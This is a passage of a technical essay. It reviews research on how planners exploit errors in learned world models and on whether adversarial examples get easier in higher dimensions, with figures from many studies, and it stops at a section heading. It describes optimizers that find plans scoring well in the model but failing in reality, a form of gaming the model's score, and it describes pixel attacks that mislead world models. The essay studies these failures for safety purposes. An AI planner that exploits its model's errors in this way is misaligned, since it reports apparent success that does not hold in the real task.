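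They then collected 3,600 episodes with the trained planners, retrained the world model on the old and new data, and trained new planners in it. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another model, PLDM. Grasps that missed although the model predicted success became much rarer. On the problems used for model selection, a second round raised PLDM's success from 83% to 90% but left LeWM's at 93%. Sommer and Schilling say that when exploitation returns is still an open question. The method also needs real failures to learn from, which a system that has to be safe on its first attempt cannot provide.

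*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a method meant to avoid collecting new episodes. People compare movements imagined by the model and say which looks more realistic, knowing, for example, that an agent should not pass through a wall. The comparisons focus on situations where several copies of the model disagree. In the experiments, a program that knew the true rules made the comparisons instead of people.

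With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted movements rose from 83.8% to 96.5% in 5 × 5 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20 × 20 mazes. The larger maze has 16 times as many cells, so a similar error rate leaves a planner far more wrongly predicted movements to choose from. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the repair reduced both prediction error and the model's uncertainty. They did not let a planner search the repaired models, so they did not measure how much exploitation the repair removed.

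Their method also depends on disagreement between copies, and copies trained on the same faulty data may make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors on Wall, which raised success to 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check.

### Where more search helps

A falling curve like the one on Wall is unusual in the published results. In most experiments that vary the amount of search, success rises and then levels off:

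- In *WA-JEPA* (2026), going from 1 to 10 rounds of the cross-entropy method raised success on PushT with LeWM from 14% to 94%. Thirty rounds added nothing.
- In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a single plan on PushT succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and in 67.4% with the standard one.
- In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), researchers varied the search from 60 to 30,000 predictions per plan. The planner levelled off at 86% on TwoRoom, 68% on Cube and 76% on Reacher.

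These curves don't rule out exploitation. A flat curve can mean that the planner has nothing left to gain, or that it solves new problems but fails as many that it used to solve. Final success rates don't distinguish between these cases. Some of the experiments also let the agent replan.

Some failures come from the planner rather than the world model. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the model's predictions with the true simulator and kept the planner and its cost function the same. Success rose only from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube, and fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom. Even with perfect predictions, the planner failed on almost a quarter of the Cube problems because it didn't find a good enough plan.

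Jia and colleagues classified each failure by which of the two causes produced it. For each failed problem, they took a plan known to work and scored it with the world model. If it scored better than every plan the planner tried, the planner had searched too little, and they call this a search failure. Otherwise, it is a scoring failure, as defined above.

| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
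|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |

The row for Wall can be true of the same model that Tian and colleagues tested, although it seems to contradict their finding that Wall was the most exploited task. Suppose an early, successful plan has a predicted cost of 5, the final, failing plan has 3, and a neat path through the door has 1. The search has moved from a good plan to a bad one because the bad one has a lower predicted cost, and it has also missed a good plan with the lowest predicted cost of the three. The settings also differ somewhat, since Jia and colleagues kept the best 10 candidates in each round rather than 30 and planned 30 movements ahead rather than 25.

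On such a problem, a much stronger planner might find the neat path, in which case exploitation would fall again as planners improve, or it might find another bad plan with a predicted cost of 0.5. Doubling the rounds made results worse on Wall, but 18,000 plans are still a tiny sample of the possible ones.

### Varying the task and the planner together

An ideal experiment would vary both dimension and planner strength and measure exploitation at every combination. None of these studies did that. Jia and colleagues came closest, with two world models, two sizes of search and two tasks. The tasks were PushT, which takes place in a plane, and Metaworld, which simulates a robot arm in three dimensions. The larger search drew four times as many candidates in each round.

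| Task | World model | Problems | Solved, standard search | Solved, four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 62 | 70 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 27 | 34 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 problems. Jia and colleagues then correlated the change in predicted cost with the change in true cost across problems. The rank correlation was 0.51 and 0.24 for the two models on PushT, but −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld. They had predicted in writing that it would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld. The difference between the tasks is clear for DINO-WM but could be chance for JEPA-WM.

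So more search improved real performance in the planar task, but in the three-dimensional one the improvement was mostly in the model's predictions. Those predictions were the source of the problem. When Jia and colleagues applied the same cost function to the simulator's own images on Metaworld, it distinguished success from failure with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. When they applied it to the model's predictions, the score was 0.54.

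The two tasks differ in their physics, images and training data as well as in dimension, so dimension may not explain this. The coarsely rounded models on PushT also produced mostly scoring failures, without any added dimension.

In a smaller test that changed fewer things at once, the same group moved the goal on PushT twice as far away, which doubled the plan dimension from 60 numbers to 120. With DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 3 of 20 failures to 13 of 25, but with JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures were still search failures. Prediction errors also have more steps to build up in a longer plan, so even the DINO-WM result does not isolate the effect of dimension. The group did not combine this test with a larger search.

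Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) controlled the errors more tightly in *Not All Errors Matter*. They built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task. They added random errors of known size to a perfect model and chose which numbers to corrupt. In two models whose total errors differed by 1%, the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the errors fell on the irrelevant numbers and 37% of the time when they fell on the relevant ones.

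In the grid world, the planner looked one, two or four steps ahead, comparing 4, 16 or 256 action sequences. Looking further ahead did no harm when the errors were in irrelevant dimensions of the state, but did increasing harm when they were in relevant ones. Adding irrelevant dimensions to the state in this grid world would therefore not make the planner's choices worse, however large the errors in those dimensions. A deeper search also lets noise build up over more steps, so these results don't separate the effect of planner strength from that of plan length.

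One of their learned models failed by underrating good plans, whereas exploitation involves overrating a bad one. Its training data came from random movements in which the agent rarely picked up the key, so the model never learned that the agent could carry it. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable and wandered around the first room, with a success rate of 0%. An experiment that only counts failures would not distinguish this serious model error from exploitation.

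A planner can still exploit its world model when it has fewer choices. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) built a two-level world model whose upper level predicts in larger time steps and takes low-dimensional actions. They found that model exploitation at the upper level was the main obstacle to better performance.

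### What the testbeds leave out

None of these planners is superhuman, and on some tasks the cross-entropy method is weaker, by the model's score, than the person or script that supplied the demonstration. In 29 of the method's 34 failures on PushT with DINO-WM, the model scored the demonstrated solution better than any of the 9,000 plans the method tried. Whenever the method failed on Metaworld, it had found a plan that the model scored at least as well as the demonstration, and all of these failures were scoring failures.

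RP1 is a better planner in a different sense, since it needs a thousandth of the predictions. But Sommer and Schilling did not report an adversarial rate, so RP1 cannot be placed on the same curve as the cross-entropy method. Their success rates also can't be compared directly with those of Tian and colleagues, because the two papers measured success too differently. For the cross-entropy method with LeWM on Reacher, Sommer and Schilling report 98.7%, while Tian and colleagues report 37%. Sommer and Schilling let the planner plan twice and counted a success as soon as both joints came within 0.1 radians of the target, whereas Tian and colleagues executed a single plan.

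No one tested a verified model either. All the learned models here are trained black boxes, at Level 1 on the scale for guaranteed-safe AI, and no expert has audited their contents. This matters for Wall because a person could have found the mistake before training by comparing the stored positions with the pictures. The 52% there is therefore weak evidence about models that people have checked line by line. It is better evidence that a mistake can go unnoticed in a widely used dataset until a planner exposes it.

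The simulators also contain no unknown variables, and the pictures show most of the known ones. Reacher may be an unintended exception, because a single picture does not show how fast the arm is moving. Sommer and Schilling gave their planners two pictures for that reason. Reacher also has the highest adversarial rate of any task except Wall, but neither study tested whether the missing speed information explains the high rate.

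## Whether adversarial examples get easier in higher dimensions

The testbed experiments don't show how exploitation changes with dimension, because their tasks differ in too many other ways. Researchers have studied a similar question for more than a decade in image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck". To make an adversarial example, someone searches for a slight change to an input that makes the model misjudge it. A good classifier can label a picture of a cat "truck" after changes too faint for a person to notice.

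A critic of guaranteed-safe AI can argue that testbeds must understate how exploitable an open-world model would be, because adversarial examples get easier to find as images get larger, and a model of the open world has vastly more inputs than a model of two rooms. The claim about images needs checking first, and even if it is true, it may not carry over to plans.

"Dimension" here means input dimension, the count of numbers that describe one image. A 64 × 64 colour image has three numbers per pixel, or 12,288 in all, each usually between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright).

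### Why most points lie near a boundary

On a globe of radius 1, about 60% of the surface lies in the northern half or within a distance of 0.2 of it. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, more than 99.99% of the surface lies in any given half or within 0.2 of it.

The squares of a point's coordinates on the unit sphere add up to 1, so in n dimensions a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. One of these coordinates is the point's height above or below the equator, which in 500 dimensions is typically about 0.045. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, and so to the other half of the sphere.

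Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It holds for a marked region of any shape that covers half the sphere, because the isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all such regions, a half-sphere gains the least from such a step. So if a classifier gives at least half of the sphere labels other than "cat", almost every point on the sphere is within a short step of one of those labels, wherever the classifier's boundaries lie.

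### What the inevitability theorems assume

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used concentration of measure to connect adversarial examples with ordinary errors. Their data came from two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on. They proved that if a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point there to the nearest error is at most about

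Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (2.33 for 99%). With an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.23 in 100 dimensions, 0.10 in 500 and 0.02 in 12,288. It holds for every classifier.

They also trained a neural network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search that stayed on the spheres still found errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was about 0.7, and in all the lower dimensions they tried, the search found no errors. It may have missed some, but an experimenter who had worked only in those lower dimensions would have had no trend to extrapolate.

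The theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors. When Gilmer and colleagues gave a simpler network unlimited training data, it learned the 500-dimensional task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it also made no errors on the random test, but more than half of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even perfect classifiers. Suppose that images fill a cube in which every number runs from 0 to 1, that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a certain class, and that the probability density of this class is nowhere more than U times that of an even spread. Take a random image from the class. The probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or gives a different label to some point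 within Euclidean distance ε is at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of images.

The formula doesn't depend on n, so for a fixed U the same total distance is enough in any dimension. But a given distance is a fainter change in a larger image. A distance of 1 spread evenly over 12,288 numbers changes each by 0.009, or about 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In a 400 × 400 picture, which has 480,000 numbers, it changes each by about a third of a step.

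The guarantee then depends on whether U stays fixed. If U grows exponentially with dimension, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues give an example where U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of dimension. They enlarged the 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that fooling the best possible classifier for the enlarged images takes the same change per pixel as fooling the best one for the originals, which makes the total distance b times as large.

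Actual classifiers did worse than the best classifier in the theorem. After ordinary training, classifiers for larger images of digits were much easier to fool. After adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, the distance needed to fool a classifier doubled each time the side of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Input dimension cannot explain the difference, because each enlarged digit consists of 3,136 numbers and each photograph of 3,072. The researchers attribute it at least partly to the photographs being more varied, which means a lower U.

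### Small classes, far apart

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what a class has to look like for robust classification to be possible. Suppose a classifier errs on at most a fraction δ of images even after an attacker has moved each one by up to ε. Then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a region whose volume is at most

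C e^(−nε),

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

The proof relies on the fact that little of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies far from its surface. In a three-dimensional ball, an outer layer 1% of the radius thick holds about 3% of the volume. In 500 dimensions, it holds more than 99%. Images that are safe from the attacker must lie deeper than ε inside the region with their label, so they must all fit in the small volume beyond that depth.

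Two classes might occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues require separation as well as small volume. If the regions are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give each region's label to everything within ε of it, and no attack of size ε on a point in a region will succeed. The condition allows some overlap, with a matching increase in errors.

In their example, again on a sphere, all points of class 1 lie within 0.1 of a pole, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only 10% of class 1 across the cut, in any number of dimensions. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing here because the density of class 1 is infinite at the pole.

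High dimension alone doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable. People recognize objects despite small changes to a picture, and Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that natural image classes are concentrated in small regions. But they prove only that a robust classifier exists under certain conditions, and training may well produce a different classifier.

### Causes inside the classifier

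If robust classifiers exist but training doesn't find them, the trend with dimension could come from the networks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues argue for this explanation in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019, first released in 2018). They point out that neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, which makes images more concentrated, so larger images ought to help a classifier.

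Their argument is easiest to follow for a single artificial neuron that adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, engineers set the weights at random with a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the sum at a steady scale. Now change every input by ε:

- If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output moves by about ε.
- If an attacker matches each sign to the sign of its weight, all the changes add up, and the output moves by about d × ε × 1/√d, which is ε√d.

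The attacker's advantage over random noise therefore grows as √d. With random weights drawn from a normal distribution, it is about 0.8√d, or roughly 90 for 12,288 inputs and 550 for 480,000. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth holds for a wide class of deep networks, almost regardless of how the layers connect. The result is first-order, meaning it uses only the slope of the network's output at the original image. It applies only at initialization, when the weights are still random and independent, and excludes networks with connections that skip layers.

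To test whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The slopes still grew roughly as √d, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it. Copying pixels adds no information and doesn't make the task harder for the best possible classifier, so the extra vulnerability here comes from the trained networks.

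Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, propose a mechanism for trained networks. Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but estimates of the number of directions of variation around a typical image run from 9 to about 32. Within a cluster of similar images, a network's weights in the remaining directions only add a constant to its calculations. These weights do no harm on ordinary images, but an attacker can change the result by moving an image along those directions. For two-layer networks, under assumptions about the data, Haldar and colleagues prove that a larger gap between the number of values and the number of directions of variation makes the necessary attack smaller without reducing accuracy on ordinary data. Unnecessary resolution would therefore make a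 classifier easier to fool.

A more recent explanation is based on the set of all images that a network assigns to a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. Over many repetitions, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the accepted region extends in nearly every direction, every image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had accepted regions of lower dimension, but even the most robust network's region had about 250 dimensions.

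Part of that pattern may come from the method. Random noise already varies in every direction, so if a tiny adjustment to it is enough to fool the network, the adjusted samples will vary in nearly every direction too. The high dimension would then be as much a result of the network being easy to fool as a cause of it. Salvatore and colleagues see their result as a warning for AI alignment, since good behaviour over an exponentially large space of inputs may be even harder to achieve than robust vision.

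### The same pictures at four resolutions

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues reported a more realistic test than enlarging small pictures by copying pixels. They shrank large pictures to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels, so that the content stayed the same while the input dimension changed. They used three datasets, which were VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the classifier has to tell which of ten AI image generators made a picture. For each dataset and resolution, they combined four network designs with four kinds of training or defence, training 192 networks in total.

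They first checked whether the assumptions behind the inevitability theorems hold for these pictures. (They also corrected the exponent in the published theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, and the formula given above includes that correction.) They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary most, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The average λ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, whereas λ would shrink towards zero as n grows if classes kept a fixed share of the cube. At the larger size, a typical class fits in a volume of about e^(−80,000) in a cube of volume 1. U is then too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

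The estimate is rough, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to generate at least 30,000 altered versions of the images in each class to calculate a volume. Still, the classes appear to meet Pal and colleagues' requirement of exponentially small volume. It is generally too hard to test on real images whether the classes are also far enough apart.

The classical theorems therefore don't imply that these classifiers will be easy to fool, but in practice they were, and more so at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the distortion an attack needed as the average squared change per number, and recorded the level at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this level fell about 6-fold on Food-30 between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400, and over 20-fold on ResynthDB. They leave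 the cause open, which could be the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data, or the design of the networks.

Smaller images are not always safer, though. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized pictures from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Under most of their attacks, robustness first rose with image size and then fell, but the initial rise did not appear under the strongest attack. They suspect that networks trained on very small images overfit, since accuracy on unaltered images was also lower at those sizes. An experimenter who used only the smallest sizes and weaker attacks would have predicted that larger images are safer.

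### Per-pixel change and total distance

The 2026 study measures distortion per number, and a 400 × 400 picture has 39 times as many numbers as a 64 × 64 one. Multiplying the average squared change by n and taking the square root gives the total Euclidean distance. For the ResNet50, a standard network design, that the researchers trained adversarially on Food-30, the results are:

| Pixels | Numbers per picture | Average squared change for 90% success | Typical change per number, in brightness steps | Total Euclidean distance |
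|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The larger pictures are easier to attack if we measure the change per number, but harder if we measure total distance, because the attacker has to move the picture more than two and a half times as far. The network and the attacks are the same in both columns, so the direction of the trend depends on how we measure distance.

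The theories above predict different results for this table. If U were fixed, or if trained networks behaved like random ones, the total distance would stay at around 2.0 while the change per number fell. If larger pictures were only enlarged copies and the classifier were the best possible, the change per number would stay at 4.5 steps and the total distance would reach 12.3. The measured total distance, 5.2, lies between these two predictions. A larger picture is more than an enlarged copy, because shrinking a picture loses detail, but it has far less than 39 times as much independent content.

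Total distance also rises for all 16 combinations of network and defence on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it falls for seven of the 16, because the average squared change falls more than 39-fold. For the ResNet50 without any defence, total distance drops from 0.29 to 0.16. For those seven combinations, larger pictures are easier to attack by either measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger where classification depends on weak cues, as in recognizing which generator made a picture.

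The right measure depends on what limits the attacker. If the attack has to go unnoticed by people, the change per pixel is a reasonable guide, since people don't see a picture as more altered just because it has more pixels. If every unit of change uses up some of the attacker's resources, total distance may be better. A planner usually faces neither limit, because it doesn't have to stay close to any particular plan.

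The 2026 study also covers targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one specific wrong answer. These are closer to model exploitation, which requires an error in the plan's favour. Assuming again that U is bounded and that every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, the researchers prove that choosing the label adds a distance of only about

√(ln(1/V₀) / π).

This is about 1.5 in any dimension for a label that covers a thousandth of the cube. The assumption about U fails for real pictures here too, but the experimental results matched the prediction. Targeted attacks needed more distortion per number than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank on all three datasets as resolution rose.

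### Attacks on some of the inputs

When researchers change an image's resolution, they also have to train a new network, so they cannot tell whether a change in vulnerability comes from the larger input or the new network. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by keeping the network fixed and limiting which changes the attacker can make. In one experiment, the team attacked a ResNet50 on 10,000 photographs of 150,528 numbers each, changing only a random selection of those numbers.

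The success rate dropped markedly only when the attacker could change fewer than about 10% of the numbers. It depended almost entirely on a single quantity,

ε × (k/n)^(1/q),

where k is the count of numbers the attacker can change and ε is the size limit on the attack. If the limit applies to each number separately, q is 1, and an attacker with a random tenth of the numbers needs changes ten times as large for the same success rate. If the limit applies to total Euclidean distance, q is 2, and the attacker needs √10, or about 3.2, times the distance. The pattern also held for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

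Godfrey and colleagues derive the formula from a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the most they can move the sum is ε times the total absolute weight of the inputs they can change. A random tenth of the inputs has about a tenth of the total absolute weight of all the inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that many small changes add up in the same way in random networks.

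Here a measured trend does support extrapolation. An engineer who knows how often attacks succeed when the attacker controls all 500 of a system's inputs can estimate the success rate for an attacker who controls a random 50. The estimate would be too low for an attacker who can choose which 50 to control, because some sets of inputs affect the output much more than others, and Godfrey and colleagues tested only random sets.

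## How the size of the plan space changes what a planner can find

Searching a world model for a plan resembles searching for an adversarial image, but has different limits. A planner can choose any action the robot can carry out, without having to keep its changes small. However, it can change the states the world model predicts only through those actions, not by editing them directly.

Someone who tampers with a robot's camera can attack its world model much as they would a classifier. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) changed each pixel slightly until the model misidentified the robot's current state. A planner using the model then starts from the wrong state. The image results apply fairly directly to this attacker, but they apply to a planner only if its actions can lead the model to the same inputs.

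### Which dimension counts

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that can adjust the states along the way as well as the actions, with a penalty for any state that the model would not predict from the one before. The model was easy to exploit when states could be adjusted. Starting from a state far from the goal, a tiny change to that state was enough to make the model predict arrival in one step, with every action set to zero. Searching over actions was less prone to this problem, so the paper's planner mostly avoids using the model's sensitivity to states.

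For a planner, the relevant count is therefore the plan dimension, which is the number of values in each action times the number of steps. In Wall, the plan dimension is 50 and the latent state has 75,264 dimensions, so plans can reach at most a 50-dimensional surface among all possible latent states. That is less than 0.1% of the latent dimensions, far below the 10% at which attacks weakened in Godfrey and colleagues' work. However, their formula gives no success rate for a planner without a size limit.

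Only about 10 of the 50 numbers affect where the agent ends up. The plan has five blocks of five movements, and only the sum of each block, which is two numbers, affects the outcome unless the wall gets in the way. Tian and colleagues tested this on the similar TwoRoom task. A network given the states before and after a block explained 96% of the variation in the sum, but one trained to predict the individual movements did slightly worse than always predicting the average. On Cube, the same reasoning reduces 125 numbers to 25. It applies less well to Reacher, where the actions are forces on the joints of an arm and their timing matters.

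This reduction assumes that anything with no effect on the real outcome also has no effect on the model's score. But a trained network receives all 50 numbers, and its score may depend on the order of the movements. If it does, the other 40 numbers would change the score without changing the outcome, and anything a planner gained by adjusting them would come entirely from exploiting the model.

A larger state dimension can leave the number of plans unchanged. Furniture in the two rooms adds numbers to the state, but a robot that cannot move the furniture has the same actions to choose from. The extra objects may still make the model's prediction errors larger.

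### A model with smooth errors

A simple model shows how the world model's largest error could depend on plan dimension. It assumes the error varies smoothly, so nearly identical plans have nearly the same error. It divides the range of each number in a plan into 10 intervals, each just wide enough for the error to change noticeably from one to the next. The space of plans with d numbers then has 10^d cells, with nearly independent errors.

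If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the earlier bound on the largest of N errors, with N = 10^d, gives

s √(2d ln 10).

The largest error therefore grows with the square root of the plan dimension. The choice of 10 intervals matters less, since using 100 intervals per number would make the bound only 1.4 times as large.

| Plan dimension | Cells | Largest error that exists | Largest error among 9,000 random plans | Largest error among a trillion random plans |
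|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3.0s | 3.0s | 3.0s |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.3s | 4.2s | 4.3s |
| 10 | 10^10 | 6.8s | 4.3s | 6.8s |
| 100 | 10^100 | 21s | 4.3s | 7.4s |

These figures depend on the errors having light tails. If the errors instead followed a power law with index 2 and scale c, the largest error would be about 10c in two dimensions and 100,000c in ten.

The table separates the errors that exist from those a planner can reach. In two dimensions, a search of 9,000 random plans puts about 90 in each cell, so it finds all the errors that exist. In ten dimensions, the same search visits fewer than one cell in a million. The largest error it finds is about the same in 10 dimensions as in 100, although the largest that exists is three times as large in 100.

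### Errors that exist and errors a planner reaches

A planner can do much better than random search by following the slope of the score. In the smooth-error model, the error has some slope along each number of the plan, and a planner that adjusts all the numbers at once can combine them. The steepest slope is about √d times the typical slope along one number. If the correlation between errors falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, the best single move in the steepest direction adds about

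0.61 s√d

to the error. That is 1.9s in 10 dimensions, 6.1s in 100 and 19s in 1,000. Above about 50 dimensions, one such move gains more than the largest error among 9,000 random plans. In 100 dimensions it changes each number by only about a tenth of a cell, much as an image attack makes a faint change to every pixel.

Real planners follow the slope of the predicted score, which combines true quality and error, so only part of each move increases the error. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both parts on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot with eight joints has to cross a maze. They reset the simulator to 720 saved states and carried out the plans that a slope-following planner had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 search steps. The true distance to the current subgoal, measured as a squared distance between latent states, was 25.3, 23.0, 22.8 and 23.4 respectively. The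 model's optimism, which is the true distance minus the predicted one, rose from 8.6 to 16.7. After the first ten steps, the search kept improving the predicted distance but hardly changed the true one.

The same group also compared plans from different sources in one world model. At each of 300 states, they ran eight plans found by the slope-following search and eight action sequences recorded in the training data. Optimism averaged 17.4 for the search plans and 1.9 for the recorded sequences. The model's ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.41 for the recorded sequences and −0.03 for the search plans. A test on recorded sequences alone would have missed the large errors that the search found in the same model.

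A weaker planner can also miss plans that exploit a model's errors. Tian and colleagues measured an adversarial rate of 0% for the cross-entropy method with DINO-WM on PointMaze. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) also used DINO-WM on PointMaze and found almost no gap between predicted and true cost for the cross-entropy method. For a gradient-based planner, the gap grew throughout the search. With replanning, the gradient-based planner reached the goal 68% of the time, compared with 92% for the cross-entropy method. The 0% rate therefore applies only to the cross-entropy method, and another planner can still exploit the model.

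### Why a curve can level off

Suppose an experimenter measures exploitation in a testbed where only two numbers in each plan matter. The largest error found rises until the search has covered the 100 cells, then stays at 3.0s however many more plans the planner tries. The curve flattens because the search has run out of new plans, so it isn't evidence that stronger planners would exploit the model no further in a larger plan space. In a 10-dimensional plan space with errors of the same typical size, the limit would be 6.8s, and a random search would need around ten billion plans to approach it.

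Planners do exhaust the plan space in the smallest testbeds. In the grid world with the key and the door, the planner compared every possible action sequence, so no search at the same depth could have been more thorough. Exhaustion is a less likely explanation for the flat curves on TwoRoom, Cube and Reacher, where the largest searches tried 30,000 plans. Even TwoRoom's plan space has about 10^10 cells if the range of each number in a plan is divided into 10 intervals. In these three testbeds, the search more probably settled on one region of the plan space and stopped exploring the rest.

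Repeating the search from different random starts can help distinguish the two, because an exhaustive search returns the same best plan every time. Liu and colleagues ran their slope-following planner three times on the same 50 mazes, and 48% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. A single run solved 72% of the tasks on average, but 92% were solved in at least one run. Starting each low-level search from 500 candidate plans instead of 100 left average success at 70%. Success had stopped improving, but the planner was still far from exhausting the space.

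High dimension can also produce a flat curve by making the search ineffective. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (Wang, Darrell and colleagues, 2026) planned movements for a human-like body with 48 numbers per action, so a two-second plan of eight actions had 384 numbers. The paper compared a search over all 384 with a search over just eight, which gave target positions on the camera image for the pelvis, head and hands. A trained network turned these targets into joint movements. With at most 384 candidates per search, the smaller space gave plans that ended 3.8 times closer to the goal. The network had also learned natural movements, so the smaller dimension may not explain the whole gain. But a planner that cannot find good plans in a 384-number space is also unlikely to find the most misleading ones, so its low exploitation would not predict how much a stronger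 planner would exploit the model.

### Experiments with larger plans

The smooth-error model predicts that exploitation gets worse when the plan space grows and the world model stays the same, if the planner can search the larger space. Arumugam and colleagues came close to testing this in Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft that has to land gently. They trained a world model, then used it to train landing policies. Each policy was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units. Each unit adds about 13 adjustable numbers, so the largest networks had about 26,000.

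As the policies grew, their scores in the world model kept rising, but their performance in the true simulation declined beyond about 250 units, or roughly 3,000 parameters. The smooth-error model predicts this pattern, though larger networks can also be easier to train, so the planner may have become stronger as the plan space grew.

Results for longer action sequences are mixed. *HaM-World* (2026) kept the trained model fixed and varied only how many steps ahead the planner looked. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, it reports returns 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual six steps on three tasks, but higher on the fourth, balancing a pole on a cart. Accumulated prediction errors could explain the declines without any increase in exploitation.

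*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) found the opposite in simulated robot-arm tasks. A planner that looked five steps ahead and did not replan succeeded in 23% of episodes, compared with 47% when it looked as far as the goal. Short plans failed partly because they stopped before the goal, where good and bad plans appeared equally far from it. Even with the true simulator in place of the model, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away and the plan stayed at five. A larger plan space therefore contains better plans as well as larger errors, and in this experiment the better plans had more effect on the success rate.

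### Whether errors keep the same size

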